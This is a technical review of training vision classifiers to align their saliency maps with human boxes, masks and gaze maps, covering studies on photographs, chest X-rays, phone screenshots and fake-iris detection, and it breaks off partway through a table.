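Enlarging the boxes tests only the effect of covering too much. Rao and colleagues did not shrink boxes, shift them or remove some of an image's boxes, and the Energy loss has no specific safeguard against these errors. If a photograph's saliency is split equally between two dogs and only one has a box, the energy score is 0.5. The score rises to 1 if the model stops highlighting the other dog, so the loss penalizes saliency on the unboxed dog as if it were background.

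A box that is too small has the same effect on the part it cuts off. If the box in the six-cell example covers only cell 3, the first map has an energy score of 0.42. Setting the saliency of the dog's other half to zero raises the score to 0.63.

How much harm this does over a whole dataset depends on which objects the annotators miss. Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that an annotator's box covers a given pixel. Averaged over annotators, the derivative becomes

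$$\frac{p_{ij}-\bar E}{T}$$

where $\bar E$ is the average energy score. Training therefore lowers saliency wherever annotators draw boxes less often than $\bar E$. Suppose they box every dog with a probability of 80% and box other regions less often. Then $\bar E$ can't exceed 0.8, and the loss never pushes a dog's saliency down on average. This is better than the outside penalty, which pushes saliency down at any pixel that annotators sometimes miss.

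Suppose annotators box 90% of large dogs but only 50% of small ones. Once $\bar E$ passes 0.5, the Energy loss starts to push down the saliency of small dogs, and it is lowest when all the saliency is on large ones. The loss can therefore tolerate random omissions but not systematic ones. The tests with enlarged boxes would not have revealed this difference.

### Boxes on 25 photographs

Since boxes take time to draw, Rao and colleagues also tested guidance with boxes on only some of the training images, while all the images kept their labels. They increased λ (by a factor of 100 for the Energy loss) to stop the explanation loss from becoming too weak.

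With boxes on 1% of the VOC images (25 photographs), the energy score of the B-cos network rose by up to 23 points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. IoU rose by only up to 1.4 points, with a loss of 2.5 points in F1. A few boxes were enough to move saliency into the right area but not to make it match the box. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. On COCO, a small share of the boxes also improved localisation, but with 10% of them F1 fell more than Sauter and colleagues expected from the other results.

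These savings matter because tight boxes are slow to draw. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), in *Extreme Clicking for Efficient Object Annotation*, cite 35 seconds for one high-quality box drawn the traditional way. The annotator clicks on the corners of an imaginary rectangle, which often lie outside the object, then adjusts them several times. Papadopoulos and colleagues instead asked people to click on the object's highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points, which took 7 seconds per box on VOC images.

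If each photograph contained three objects, drawing boxes for 25 photographs would take about 9 minutes at 7 seconds per box, or 44 minutes at 35 seconds. The whole VOC training set would take about 15 hours at the faster rate or 73 hours at the slower one. Since the Energy loss tolerates loose boxes, annotators might be able to skip most of the adjustments.

Rao and colleagues chose boxes because segmentation masks are much more expensive, but masks might be affordable when so few images need marking. Sauter and colleagues compared boxes and masks on 8% of the VOC images, about 200 photographs, and found that boxes gave slightly better results. They suggest that the background just around an object may help the model classify it. But they ran each test only once, and any score based on boxes would favour the network trained on boxes. They also used the same number of images for boxes and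 masks, so their comparison doesn't show which makes better use of an annotator's time.

### The usual cost in accuracy

Guidance improved the maps more reliably than the predictions. Rao and colleagues found that better localisation came with a lower F1 in most settings, though some models improved on both. One X-DNN gained 7.2 points in energy score and 1.4 in F1, and another gained 11.9 points in IoU and 1.4 in F1. With medical boxes, *Learning from the Right Regions* found that guidance improved the maps of all four networks but had small and inconsistent effects on classification.

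The trade-off between energy score and F1 depended on the network. When Rao and colleagues guided the maps at the input, the B-cos network reached an energy score of 71.7% with an F1 of 79.4%. The highest energy scores for the ordinary network and the X-DNN were 55.8% and 62.3%, each with an F1 of only about 69%. Guiding a B-cos network at a middle layer improved its input-level maps by a similar amount and made training 1.7 times as fast.

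Rao and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the similarity between the training and test images. A shortcut that still holds in the test images is useful evidence there, as in the two-weight example.

People also use context. Sauter and colleagues asked 110 people whether cars in six images were real or toys, first showing only the car and then the whole picture. Participants changed their answers 99 times after seeing the whole picture, and 80% of these changes were from wrong to right. The researchers chose images where they expected context to matter, so the survey shows only that it sometimes does.

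### Birds on the wrong background

Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, a set of composite images of birds on land or water, to test whether guidance helps when the background becomes misleading. In the training images, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. The researchers used bounding boxes for a random 1% of the training images, or about 48. They also removed landbirds on water and waterbirds on land from the validation images, so they couldn't use these combinations to choose the best model.

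The table shows accuracy in percent for the B-cos network guided at the input and the ordinary network guided at the final layer. Guided results are averages over four runs and unguided ones over two.

| Network | Guidance | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | None | 37.2 | 43.4 | 68.7 |
| B-cos | L1 | 37.0 | 51.1 | 69.5 |
| B-cos | Energy | 40.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 |
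| Ordinary | None | 39.6 | 53.7 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary | L1 | 57.1 | 55.4 | 77.8 |
| Ordinary | Energy | 56.1 | 60.7 | 78.1 |

In their main results, Rao and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy for the B-cos network rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with L1. Sauter and colleagues got similar figures from single runs, with 40.5% without guidance, 55.0% with Energy and 52.1% with L1.

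But "worst group" here always means waterbirds on land, and the B-cos network did worse on landbirds on water. Its accuracy on that lowest-scoring group rose only from 37.2% to 40.4% with the Energy loss and did not improve with the L1 loss. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the background was still misleading the network on most images of landbirds on water.

The ordinary network improved much more. Its lowest group accuracy rose from 39.6% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 55.4% with L1, although some of these results varied by several points between runs. The two losses performed about equally well here, so the Energy loss's advantage on enlarged boxes did not appear in every test with normal-sized boxes.

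Rao and colleagues also reversed the task, training the networks to identify the background and marking everything outside the bird's box as relevant. Overall accuracy for the B-cos network rose from 80.1% to 83.6% with the Energy loss and 82.2% with L1. For the ordinary network, it fell in three of the four combinations of loss and layer. The largest drop was 4.4 points, with L1 applied at the input.

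## Chest X-rays: penalising only the strongest evidence outside a radiologist's box

The Energy loss tolerates loose boxes, but it penalises all saliency outside them, however faint. Zubair Faruqui and Rahul Dubey tried a milder loss on chest X-rays, where boxes are expensive because radiologists draw them. Their loss ignores the weaker part of the saliency map and penalises only strong evidence outside the box. They tested one version on single findings in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (May 2026) and another on 14 findings at once in *Learning from the Right Regions* (October 2026).

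### Boxes from three radiologists

Both studies use VinDr-CXR, a public collection of X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022). Seventeen radiologists, each with at least eight years of experience, drew rectangles around findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Three of them independently read each of the 15,000 training images. For each of another 3,000 images, two senior radiologists reviewed the three readings and decided on the final boxes.

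The readers often disagreed. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (Tschirschwitz, Benz and colleagues, 2023) measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.79 over the whole dataset but only 0.29 on images where at least one reader had drawn a box, so most of the agreement was about healthy chests.

The readers of an image also sometimes all missed the same abnormality. For *Prevention is better than cure* (Hryniewska, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2023), a radiologist checked ten "no finding" images from each of the 17 readers and found missed abnormalities in 32 of the 170. That is one person's opinion on a small sample, but 19% is high for images that three specialists had cleared. Hryniewska and colleagues also found that some readers drew one large box around several lesions while others boxed each lesion separately.

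Faruqui and Dubey merge the three readers' boxes for each finding, which can't recover a lesion that all three missed.

### One mask for each finding

Abnormal chest X-rays usually show several findings. In the October study's test set, the 440 abnormal images averaged about 3.5 findings and eight boxes each. If the loss compared every map with a single mask of all the boxes, the network could satisfy it by highlighting a boxed heart as evidence for a lung nodule. Faruqui and Dubey therefore compute a separate Grad-CAM map for each finding and compare it only with that finding's boxes.

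They scale each map to run from 0 to 1 and discard everything below 0.5. With $G_{ij}$ for the saliency that remains and $M_{ij}$ for the mask, the loss for one finding in one image is

$$\ell = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}}$$

This is the share of the strong saliency that falls outside the boxes. Without the cut-off at 0.5, it would be the Energy loss plus a constant. Like the Energy loss, it doesn't require the map to fill the box.

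The next step is to average the losses within each finding and then across findings. Suppose a training batch contains eight images of an enlarged aorta, each with a loss of 0.2, and one of a collapsed lung with a loss of 0.9. A plain average of the nine losses is 0.28, and the collapsed lung gets a ninth of the weight. Averaging by finding gives 0.55, and the collapsed lung gets half the weight. This matters on VinDr-CXR, where a majority of readers marked an enlarged aorta in 2,348 training images and a collapsed lung in only 58. However, a bad box on a rare finding also gets more weight.

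The explanation loss skips any finding without a box in the image. With an empty mask, the formula would give 1 for every map, so training would have nothing to improve.

### What happens to a lesion without a box

Suppose the map for "nodule" has eight cells. Two cells contain a boxed nodule and have saliencies of 1.0 and 0.8. A third contains a nodule that all the readers missed. The other five contain healthy tissue, with saliencies of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.

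| Saliency of the missed nodule | Share of all saliency outside the box | Share of strong saliency outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Both losses lower the missed nodule's saliency from 0.6. The loss with the cut-off stops lowering it once it falls below half the maximum, while the other continues to zero, as happened with the unboxed dog. The cut-off therefore lets the network keep some of the evidence from the nodule, but also lets it keep a weak shortcut to the same extent.

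The penalty doesn't correct the network when the missed nodule dominates the map. If the nodule has a saliency of 1.0 and both boxed cells are below 0.5, all the strong saliency lies outside the box and the loss is 1. A small change to the map leaves the loss at 1, so its derivative is zero. The network therefore isn't pushed away from the missed nodule, but it also isn't pushed away from a shortcut that dominates the map to the same extent. The penalty is most useful when the network already gives the boxed region some weight.

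If the missed nodule is the only one in the image, there is no box and no explanation loss. But the 14 abnormalities are all findings that radiologists were supposed to box, so the image presumably also has a negative label for "nodule", and the classification loss trains the network to predict that no nodule is present. For the abnormalities that Hryniewska and colleagues found in "no finding" images, this wrong label is a bigger problem than anything in the explanation loss.

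### Results for 14 findings

Faruqui and Dubey divided the 15,000 images into 12,000 for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for testing. They trained one convolutional network, EfficientNet-B1, and three transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information across the patches. For each network they tried ten guidance strengths from 0.1 to 1, plus a baseline with no guidance.

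The table compares the baseline with a guidance strength of 1. Saliency precision is another name for the energy score, computed here with the boxes for each finding. Micro-F1 pools the yes-or-no decisions for all findings. Mean average precision measures how well the network ranks images for each finding and gives all 14 findings equal weight.

| Network | Saliency precision | Micro-F1 | Mean average precision |
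|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 | 0.635 → 0.669 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 | 0.506 → 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 | 0.539 → 0.535 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 | 0.621 → 0.666 |

The maps changed greatly, and most of the change came at the lowest strength, 0.1, where saliency precision was already between 0.42 and 0.55 for all four networks.

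Classification changed much less. Three networks improved on both scores and ViT-B/32 got slightly worse. Its precision fell from 0.675 to 0.561 while its recall rose from 0.594 to 0.688, so it reported more findings and a larger share of them were wrong. Its mean average precision, which doesn't depend on a decision threshold, hardly changed. The share of images for which it got all 14 answers right fell from 0.730 to 0.724, while ViT-B/16's share rose from 0.715 to 0.736. Neither network's result is impressive, because 1,060 of the 1,500 test images have no abnormality and a network that never reported one would score 0.707.

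Each setting had only one training run, so the gains in classification might be noise. Micro-F1 varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between guidance strengths for the same network, about as much as the largest difference between guided and unguided training. The gains in saliency precision are far too large to be noise, although precision was erratic for ViT-B/32, which reached 0.552 at one strength and only 0.403 at the highest strength.

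The measure also favours the method, because both the loss and the score use Grad-CAM maps. Faruqui and Dubey say that their results show better agreement between Grad-CAM and the boxes, not fidelity. For the three transformers, they treat the Grad-CAM weights as constants when computing the gradient of the explanation loss, so this loss can change the layers that produce the feature maps but not the later layers that turn those features into a prediction.

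Supervising something other than the saliency map may not change the map. *CheXthought* (2026) trained a model on coordinates where radiologists had looked, then compared its Grad-CAM maps with human attention on 300 new X-rays. Agreement improved for some findings, including consolidation, but fell for others, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart. Applying a loss directly to the Grad-CAM map is evidently a much more dependable way to change it.

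Position alone could explain part of the improvement. The two most common findings in VinDr-CXR are an enlarged aorta and an enlarged heart, which are in nearly the same place in every patient, so a network could score well by learning where the heart usually is. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) describes a control that keeps a model's predicted box but moves it elsewhere in the image. Faruqui and Dubey did not use such a control. They also took their test images from the 15,000 with three independent readings, not from the 3,000 with reviewed boxes, so the test boxes have the same omissions as the training boxes.

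Small findings remained difficult, and the guided maps were worst for scarring of the lungs and thickening of their lining, where a box can be much smaller than one Grad-CAM cell. Some of Swin-B's evidence for an enlarged heart also fell on the blank border added to make the image square.

It is also unclear how much a better map would help a doctor. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) took two networks trained without guidance and tested them at another hospital. On VinDr-CXR, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside a radiologist's box for only 33% of findings with one network and 22% with the other. They also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to the network's confidence barely improved predictions of which answers were wrong, and for one network it made them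 worse on VinDr-CXR. Guided maps might be more informative, but they did not test any.

### The earlier rule: keeping the top half

In the May study, Faruqui and Dubey trained a separate DenseNet-121 for each of seven findings, with equal numbers of positive and negative images. Their loss had the same form, but they defined the strong part of the map as the top *k*% of pixels. They set *k* to 50 after trying other values.

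This rule is much less selective than it sounds because half the map always counts as strong. If the box covers 10% of the image, at least 80% of the strong pixels must lie outside it. In the eight-cell example, only two of the four strongest cells are boxed, so the loss is 0.5 whether the missed nodule has a saliency of 0.6 or 0. A weak response to a missed lesion also counts as strong if it is above the median, whereas it would not count under the later rule.

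As written, the formula counts the pixels that pass the threshold, and a count has no useful derivative. The code presumably keeps those pixels' saliency values instead, as the October version does.

Faruqui and Dubey tested guidance strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. As the strength increased, a larger share of all saliency fell inside the boxes, but the maps reached fewer of the boxes, and a smaller share of the top half of the saliency fell inside them. Strong guidance apparently concentrated the saliency on some of the areas the radiologists had marked and left little on the others. Median accuracy stayed about the same, while the mean fell slightly and the spread widened, so stronger guidance probably reduced accuracy on a few tasks and had little effect on most.

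Faruqui and Dubey also compared seven ways to define the score that Grad-CAM differentiates. Their networks had two outputs, $z_1$ for disease and $z_0$ for no disease. Six of the scores used the difference between the outputs or between the corresponding probabilities, either unchanged, as an absolute value or squared. They report that differences between outputs gave better maps than differences between probabilities, and that the squared version was the most consistent.

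This result is puzzling, because the six scores should produce almost the same maps. Write $d = z_1 - z_0$. The difference in probabilities is then $\tanh(d/2)$, so every score is some function $g(d)$, and by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial g(d)}{\partial A} = g'(d)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial A}$$

The factor $g'(d)$ is a single number for the whole image, so scaling the map to run from 0 to 1 removes its magnitude. When the network predicts disease, $g'(d)$ is positive for all six scores and the maps are identical. When it wrongly predicts no disease, the sign flips for both the absolute and squared versions. The squared difference therefore has no advantage over the absolute one in exact arithmetic. The reported gap must come from rounding, which can matter when probabilities are close to 0 or 1, or from variation between single training runs.

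The seventh score, $z_1$ alone, did badly, which makes sense because adding the same amount to both outputs changes $z_1$ but not the prediction. The October networks have one output per finding, which plays the role of $d$, so they avoid this problem.

### Penalising only regions that drive the prediction

Saliency is one way to decide which evidence is strong. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, instead cover parts of the image and see how the prediction changes. They divide the image into 50 regions and search for a small set that supports the prediction. For a set of regions $S$, the score is

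$$F(S) = p(y \mid S) + 1 - p(y \mid \text{all regions except } S)$$

where $p(y \mid S)$ is the network's confidence in the correct label when it sees only $S$. The score is high if $S$ is enough for the prediction and the rest of the image is not. The search adds one region at a time, always the one that raises the score most. It stops after ten regions, or sooner if the chosen regions alone give a confidence above 0.8.

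Training then adds two penalties:

- The deviation loss applies if the first region chosen, $v_1$, lies outside the human mask. It equals $F(\{v_1\})$.
- The redundancy loss applies to each later region outside the mask. It equals the amount by which that region raised the score.

Regions that the search never selects receive no penalty, so most of the context is unaffected. Chen and colleagues apply the losses once every ten training steps, and only to images that the network already classifies correctly with confidence above 0.75.

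Whether an unmarked object escapes the penalty depends on how strongly the marked one supports the network's prediction. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, each in its own region, and only one has an annotation mask. The network's confidence in "dog" is 0.95 when both are visible and 0.05 when neither is.

| Confidence from the marked dog alone | Confidence from the unmarked dog alone | Deviation loss | Redundancy loss |
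|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0 |

In the first case, the marked dog is enough to stop the search, so the loss doesn't penalise the unmarked dog. In the second, the marked dog is not quite enough, so the search also selects the unmarked dog, and the loss penalises it. The loss therefore penalises extra evidence only in images where the marked evidence falls just short. Similarly, it would penalise a missed lesion on an X-ray unless the boxed lesion alone was enough to stop the search.

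The redundancy loss can also change the network's confidence in ways an annotator wouldn't want. Training treats the earlier score as fixed, so it can reduce the 0.80 only by making the network less confident when both dogs are visible or more confident when neither is. The ordinary classification loss opposes the first change.

### Results on images and interface clicks

Chen and colleagues compared their method with three losses that act on everything outside the mask: the input-gradient penalty from Ross and colleagues, an outside penalty on Grad-CAM-type maps, and an L1 loss on the same maps. They ran the comparison on two sets of photographs with object masks, Saliency-Bench and ImageNet-S. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over three runs. CLIP is a network pretrained on images and their captions.

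| Dataset | Network | No guidance | Input gradient | Outside penalty | L1 | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench | CLIP | 61.61 | 62.50 | 61.73 | 61.80 | 65.43 |
| Saliency-Bench | ViT | 53.82 | 53.59 | 52.04 | 53.05 | 58.06 |
| Saliency-Bench | ResNet-101 | 41.16 | 55.67 | 55.36 | 55.33 | 55.90 |
| ImageNet-S | CLIP | 79.05 | 79.59 | 79.05 | 79.25 | 79.84 |
| ImageNet-S | ViT | 79.05 | 79.17 | 70.07 | 70.78 | 79.44 |
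| ImageNet-S | ResNet-101 | 70.30 | 70.97 | 72.65 | 72.74 | 73.14 |

The new method had the highest accuracy in every row, though sometimes by less than the variation between runs. With ViT on ImageNet-S, the outside penalty and the L1 loss lowered accuracy by eight or nine points. Suppressing all context may have caused this drop. But the input-gradient penalty also covers everything outside the mask and did not lower accuracy, so the type of map or the guidance strength may matter as much.

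On that row, the selective method also improved the maps less than the other three methods did. Chen and colleagues found that the top evidence landed on the object 87.0% of the time without guidance, 87.7% with their method, and 90% to 91% with the other three. The method may have preserved accuracy there partly because it changed the network very little. On Saliency-Bench, accuracy rose by about four points for CLIP and ViT, while their maps improved by less than two.

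Masks can also help without any explanation loss. Chen and colleagues used the masks to blank out each image's background or swap it for another, then trained the same networks on the edited images. One of these two simple methods was the most accurate in three of the six comparisons, and the new method was the most accurate in the other three. Its average was about one point higher than that of either simple method, but each pass through the training images took between 1.8 and 10.9 times as long as in ordinary training.

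These experiments used segmentation masks, not boxes, so they don't test whether the method works with coarse marks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that coarse marks could weaken or bias the training, and leave noisy marks to future work.

They also applied the method to AgentCPM-GUI, a model that predicts where to tap on a phone screenshot. They collected 936 single-tap tasks and used the box around the correct button or icon as the mask. The model tapped inside the correct box 84.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 89.2% with the new losses. Fine-tuning on screenshots with the area outside the box sometimes hidden or blurred gave 86.2%, and reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate taps gave 87.7%.

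These percentages are all consistent with a test set of 65 tasks, of which the new method would have got 58 right, reinforcement learning 57 and ordinary fine-tuning 55. Each method had only one training run, so differences this small could easily be chance. These marks were also neither coarse nor incomplete, because buttons have exact edges and each task had only one target.

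## Iris images: which kind of human mark helps, and how many are needed

The studies of photographs and X-rays mostly varied the loss rather than the marks, but a series of University of Notre Dame studies on fake irises trained networks with much the same loss on different kinds of marks. *VISER* (Dowling, Piland and colleagues, 2026) compared regions that people marked by hand with maps of where people looked.

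### Recognising a new kind of fake

An iris scanner identifies people by the texture of the ring around the pupil. An impostor might hold a printed iris up to the scanner, and someone avoiding recognition might wear a patterned contact lens. A separate network therefore checks whether the image shows a real, healthy eye. The Notre Dame dataset has 198 images of real, healthy eyes and 567 of seven abnormal types, including printouts, glass eyes, diseased eyes and the eyes of dead people.

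With 20,000 training images, these networks missed only 0.7% of abnormal images of the types they were trained on. But attackers keep inventing new types, so Dowling and colleagues removed one type at a time from the training images and tested the networks on that type. They trained 12 networks for each of the seven types, or 84 for each kind of mark. They set each network's decision threshold so that it wrongly rejected 1% of real irises, then measured the share of abnormal images it accepted as real.

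All the guided networks used the CYBORG loss. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, give its general form, which with a squared difference is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}(h_{ij}-s_{ij})^2$$

Here $h$ is the human map, $s$ is the network's saliency map and $N$ is the number of cells. Since α weights the classification loss, a small α means strong guidance. The saliency map is a class activation map, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that sums the last feature maps, weighted by the final layer. The loss penalises saliency on every unmarked cell. Where only one person in five marked a cell, $h$ is 0.2 and the loss pushes saliency towards 0.2, so a cue that most people left out is treated as mostly irrelevant.

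Boyd, Bowyer and Czajka (2021) collected the hand marks for *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning*. They asked 150 people with no training in iris recognition to classify images and highlight at least five regions that supported each decision. About five people marked each image, and the researchers kept only the marks of those who classified it correctly.

The gaze maps came from *AutoSIGHT* (Dowling, Porubcin and Czajka, 2025), which recorded the eye movements of 6 experts and 53 non-experts. Participants judged each image with no time limit, then explained their decision aloud. *VISER* tested maps from the whole recording and from the first judgement alone, both with and without a clustering algorithm that removed isolated fixations (points where the eye rests). For comparison, other networks learned from automatic outlines of the iris, which involve no human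 judgement about the image.

### Gaze maps against hand marks

The table shows the percentage of abnormal images that got through without guidance, and how many percentage points that figure changed with each kind of mark. It includes the hand-mark and gaze versions with the best averages, along with the uncleaned gaze maps from the whole recording.

| Type left out of training | No marks | Iris outlines | Hand marks | Gaze, whole recording | Gaze, first judgement, cleaned |
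|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printouts | 55.4 | −5.2 | +8.8 | −27.7 | −36.2 |
| Diseased eyes | 93.8 | +2.1 | −5.4 | −2.1 | −4.1 |
| Eyes of dead people | 83.2 | +6.2 | +4.2 | +1.5 | +5.5 |
| Computer-generated irises | 98.3 | +0.9 | +0.9 | −6.7 | −14.1 |
| Printouts of eyes with patterned lenses | 23.4 | +9.2 | +1.7 | +8.2 | +16.0 |
| Patterned lenses | 91.7 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −12.0 | −6.0 |
| Artificial eyes | 98.7 | +0.9 | +0.9 | −23.5 | −35.5 |
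| Average | 77.8 | +1.2 | +1.1 | −8.9 | −10.6 |

All four versions of the gaze maps lowered the average error, by 8.2 to 10.6 points, while all three versions of the hand marks raised it, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Cleaning improved the gaze maps taken from the first judgement but made those taken from the whole recording slightly worse.

Nearly all the improvement came from printouts and artificial eyes. Across the other five types, the average change with gaze ranged from a drop of 2.2 points to a rise of 1.5, depending on the version. Even the best version missed about two thirds of the abnormal images.

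Gaze made the error worse on the eyes of dead people and on printouts of eyes with patterned lenses. In the worst case, with cleaned maps from the whole recording, the error on the printouts rose from 23% to 45%. Dowling and colleagues report that no gaze method was significantly worse than the baseline on any image type. But a 22-point rise over 12 runs would be significant unless the results varied by roughly 25 points between runs, so the lack of significance is only weak evidence that gaze does no harm.

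Hand marks and iris outlines also raised the error on these two types, so the harm isn't specific to gaze. Printed lenses were not entirely new to the network, because the training images presumably still included ordinary printouts and patterned lenses. The unguided network may already have learned the right cues from those images, and guidance may have made it rely on them less. Boyd and colleagues suggest that one sign of a dead person's eye is the metal retractors that hold the eyelids open. If no training image shows a retractor, annotators can't mark one, and guidance towards other parts of the image may make the network less likely to detect it.

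The pooled results show how uncertain the averages are. They weight the seven types differently from the plain averages.

| Marks | Pooled error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze, first judgement, cleaned | 0.677 | 0.418 to 0.935 |
| Gaze, whole recording | 0.692 | 0.439 to 0.945 |
| None | 0.795 | 0.542 to 1.048 |
| Hand marks | 0.834 | 0.619 to 1.050 |
| Iris outlines | 0.868 | 0.677 to 1.058 |

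The intervals overlap heavily, and three extend above 1, the highest possible error rate. They are wide mostly because some types are much harder than others for every method. Comparing each method with the baseline on the same type removes that source of variation. For the best gaze method, the average change across the seven types is −10.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −29 to +8. The method did significantly better than the baseline on four types, but these results don't establish that it would help on an eighth type.

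The test sets were also small. The reported error rates are consistent with only 57 to 95 abnormal images per type. If the real test irises came from the 198 in the dataset, one or two images determined the 1% threshold, which would help explain the large differences between runs.

### Do hand marks leave out what the eye uses?

Dowling and colleagues argue that gaze directly records what a person looks at, while a hand mark records only what the person then chooses to point out. Subtle textures may influence the person's decision without being marked. If so, hand marks leave out relevant regions, which the loss then trains the network to ignore.

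They also blame the instruction to mark five regions, since some people may have added unimportant regions to reach five and others may have needed more. The original instruction was to mark at least five, so only the first concern is reasonable.

The experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, since the two sets of marks differ in several other ways:

- Only the gaze study included experts, who classified 46 of 54 images correctly on average, compared with 38 for non-experts.
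- The hand marks came only from people who had classified the image correctly, while the gaze maps apparently averaged everyone's.
- About five people marked each image by hand, but fewer than four looked at each image in the gaze study.

Gaze maps are more spread out than hand marks, but the researchers ruled out this difference as the reason the hand marks didn't help. They blurred the hand marks until the two had the same entropy, a measure of spread, and the blurred marks still didn't help. A more direct test would record gaze and hand marks from the same people on the same images, then check whether the regions that appear only in the gaze maps improve the network.

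*VISER* also has no control for the general effect of training on gaze-shaped maps. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) trained one network on gaze maps from other images as a control. The network trained on the correct maps matched human attention better, so the gain in alignment depended on what people had looked at in each image. A similar test with irises would show whether accuracy also depends on what people looked at.

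People can look at irrelevant parts of an image and skip relevant ones. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) tested several ways of training a model that answers questions about images. The best one let the larger model that wrote the training examples choose which fixations to use and add other regions. The CYBORG loss doesn't allow this kind of selection or addition.

Spoken explanations can also record what people notice. Piland, Dowling and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Multimodal LLMs Gain Biometric Expertise via Human Salience*, put examiners' descriptions of irises into the prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. Without retraining, the model did better on 224 images than both a specialised network and human examiners.

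### Why the same hand marks had helped before

In earlier studies, the hand marks that failed in *VISER* had improved results. The first was the 2021 study that collected them, which had no explanation loss. Boyd and colleagues instead blurred the training images wherever people had made few marks. If a fraction ρ of annotators marked a region, the strength of the blur was

$$\sigma = \sigma_{\max}(1-\rho)^4$$

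A region that one of five annotators marked got 41% of the maximum blur, and a region that three marked got less than 3%. The method therefore kept most of the detail in a region even if some annotators had not marked it. Boyd and colleagues also tested on types left out of training, and the marks helped on all seven. Their test was stricter than *VISER*'s in one respect, because they removed the printed lenses from training when testing on printouts or patterned lenses.

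However, the baseline in that study was unusually weak. Its training set included copies of each image blurred all over, and it rejected 93% of real irises on a separate test set. The 2024 study found that those copies had made the baseline worse. Without them, the unguided network had an AUC of 0.881 on that test set, compared with 0.890 for the network trained on selectively blurred images.

The same study found a larger gain with the CYBORG loss. In *Grains of Saliency*, Crum, Webster and Czajka (2024) used this loss to test how detailed the marks need to be. They made three versions of each image's marks: a graded map showing how many people had marked each pixel, a flat region covering every pixel anyone had marked, and a box around that region. The table gives AUC averaged over three kinds of network.

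| Marks | Boyd and colleagues (2024) | Crum and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.886 |
| Automatic iris outline | 0.897 | 0.885 |
| Box | not tested | 0.887 |
| Flat region | not tested | 0.910 |
| Graded map | 0.922 | 0.898 |

The flat region probably did best because, unlike the graded map, it gives full weight to a cue that only one person noticed. But most of its advantage came from one kind of network, and each result is an average of only three runs. The box did no better than using no marks, perhaps because a box around scattered marks covers most of the eye.

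Both studies used the same 765 marked images, but Boyd and colleagues tuned α and the distance measure for each network, while Crum and colleagues fixed α at 0.5. Tuning may explain why the graded map and the automatic outline did better in Boyd and colleagues' study. *VISER* and *Grains of Saliency* both found that iris outlines don't help.

Boyd and colleagues also tested whether the content of the hand marks mattered by replacing them. The average AUC was 0.888 with random noise, 0.863 with a blob in the centre of the image, and 0.825 with inverted marks. The hand marks therefore contained useful information about each image.

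The conflict with *VISER* probably comes from differences in testing. Both 2024 studies used images from a competition, and four of the five abnormal types in those images had also been in the training set. AUC also covers all decision thresholds, while *VISER* used a single strict one. Hand marks may help a network recognise new examples of familiar types of fakes but not unfamiliar types.

*Grains of Saliency* concluded that detailed methods such as eye tracking bring no extra benefit for irises, but it had not tested any gaze maps. *VISER*'s results now suggest that eye tracking does bring an extra benefit.

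### How much is a marked image worth?

Boyd and colleagues estimated how many unmarked images hand marks can replace by adding images until a network trained without marks matched one trained with them. This took 2.4 to 2.6 times as many images, so matching the 765 marked irises required about 1,900 unmarked ones. For chest X-rays with radiologists' gaze maps, it took 5.3 to 6.1 times as many. The radiologists' gaze was recorded while they dictated their reports, so the recording took them no extra time.

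Collecting the iris gaze maps took extra time. A session of 54 images lasted about half an hour, including the spoken explanations, and the researchers discarded recordings from 19 of the 78 participants because of poor quality. *VISER* did not test smaller numbers of gaze maps, so it is unclear how many a network needs.

### Networks that mark images for other networks

Another way to save effort is to have a network extend a small set of marks to new images. Crum, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching AI to Teach*, did this in three steps:

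1. They trained ten networks on the 765 hand-marked irises with the CYBORG loss and chose the one with the best validation score as the teacher.
2. The teacher classified 764 new images, and its saliency maps became the marks for those images.
3. They trained ten new networks, the students, on the new images and the teacher's maps.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with teachers trained on the same 765 images without human marks. The table gives the AUC on the competition images. The first two columns are for networks trained without a teacher.

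| Network | Hand marks, original images | No marks, new images | Teacher without human marks | Teacher with human marks |
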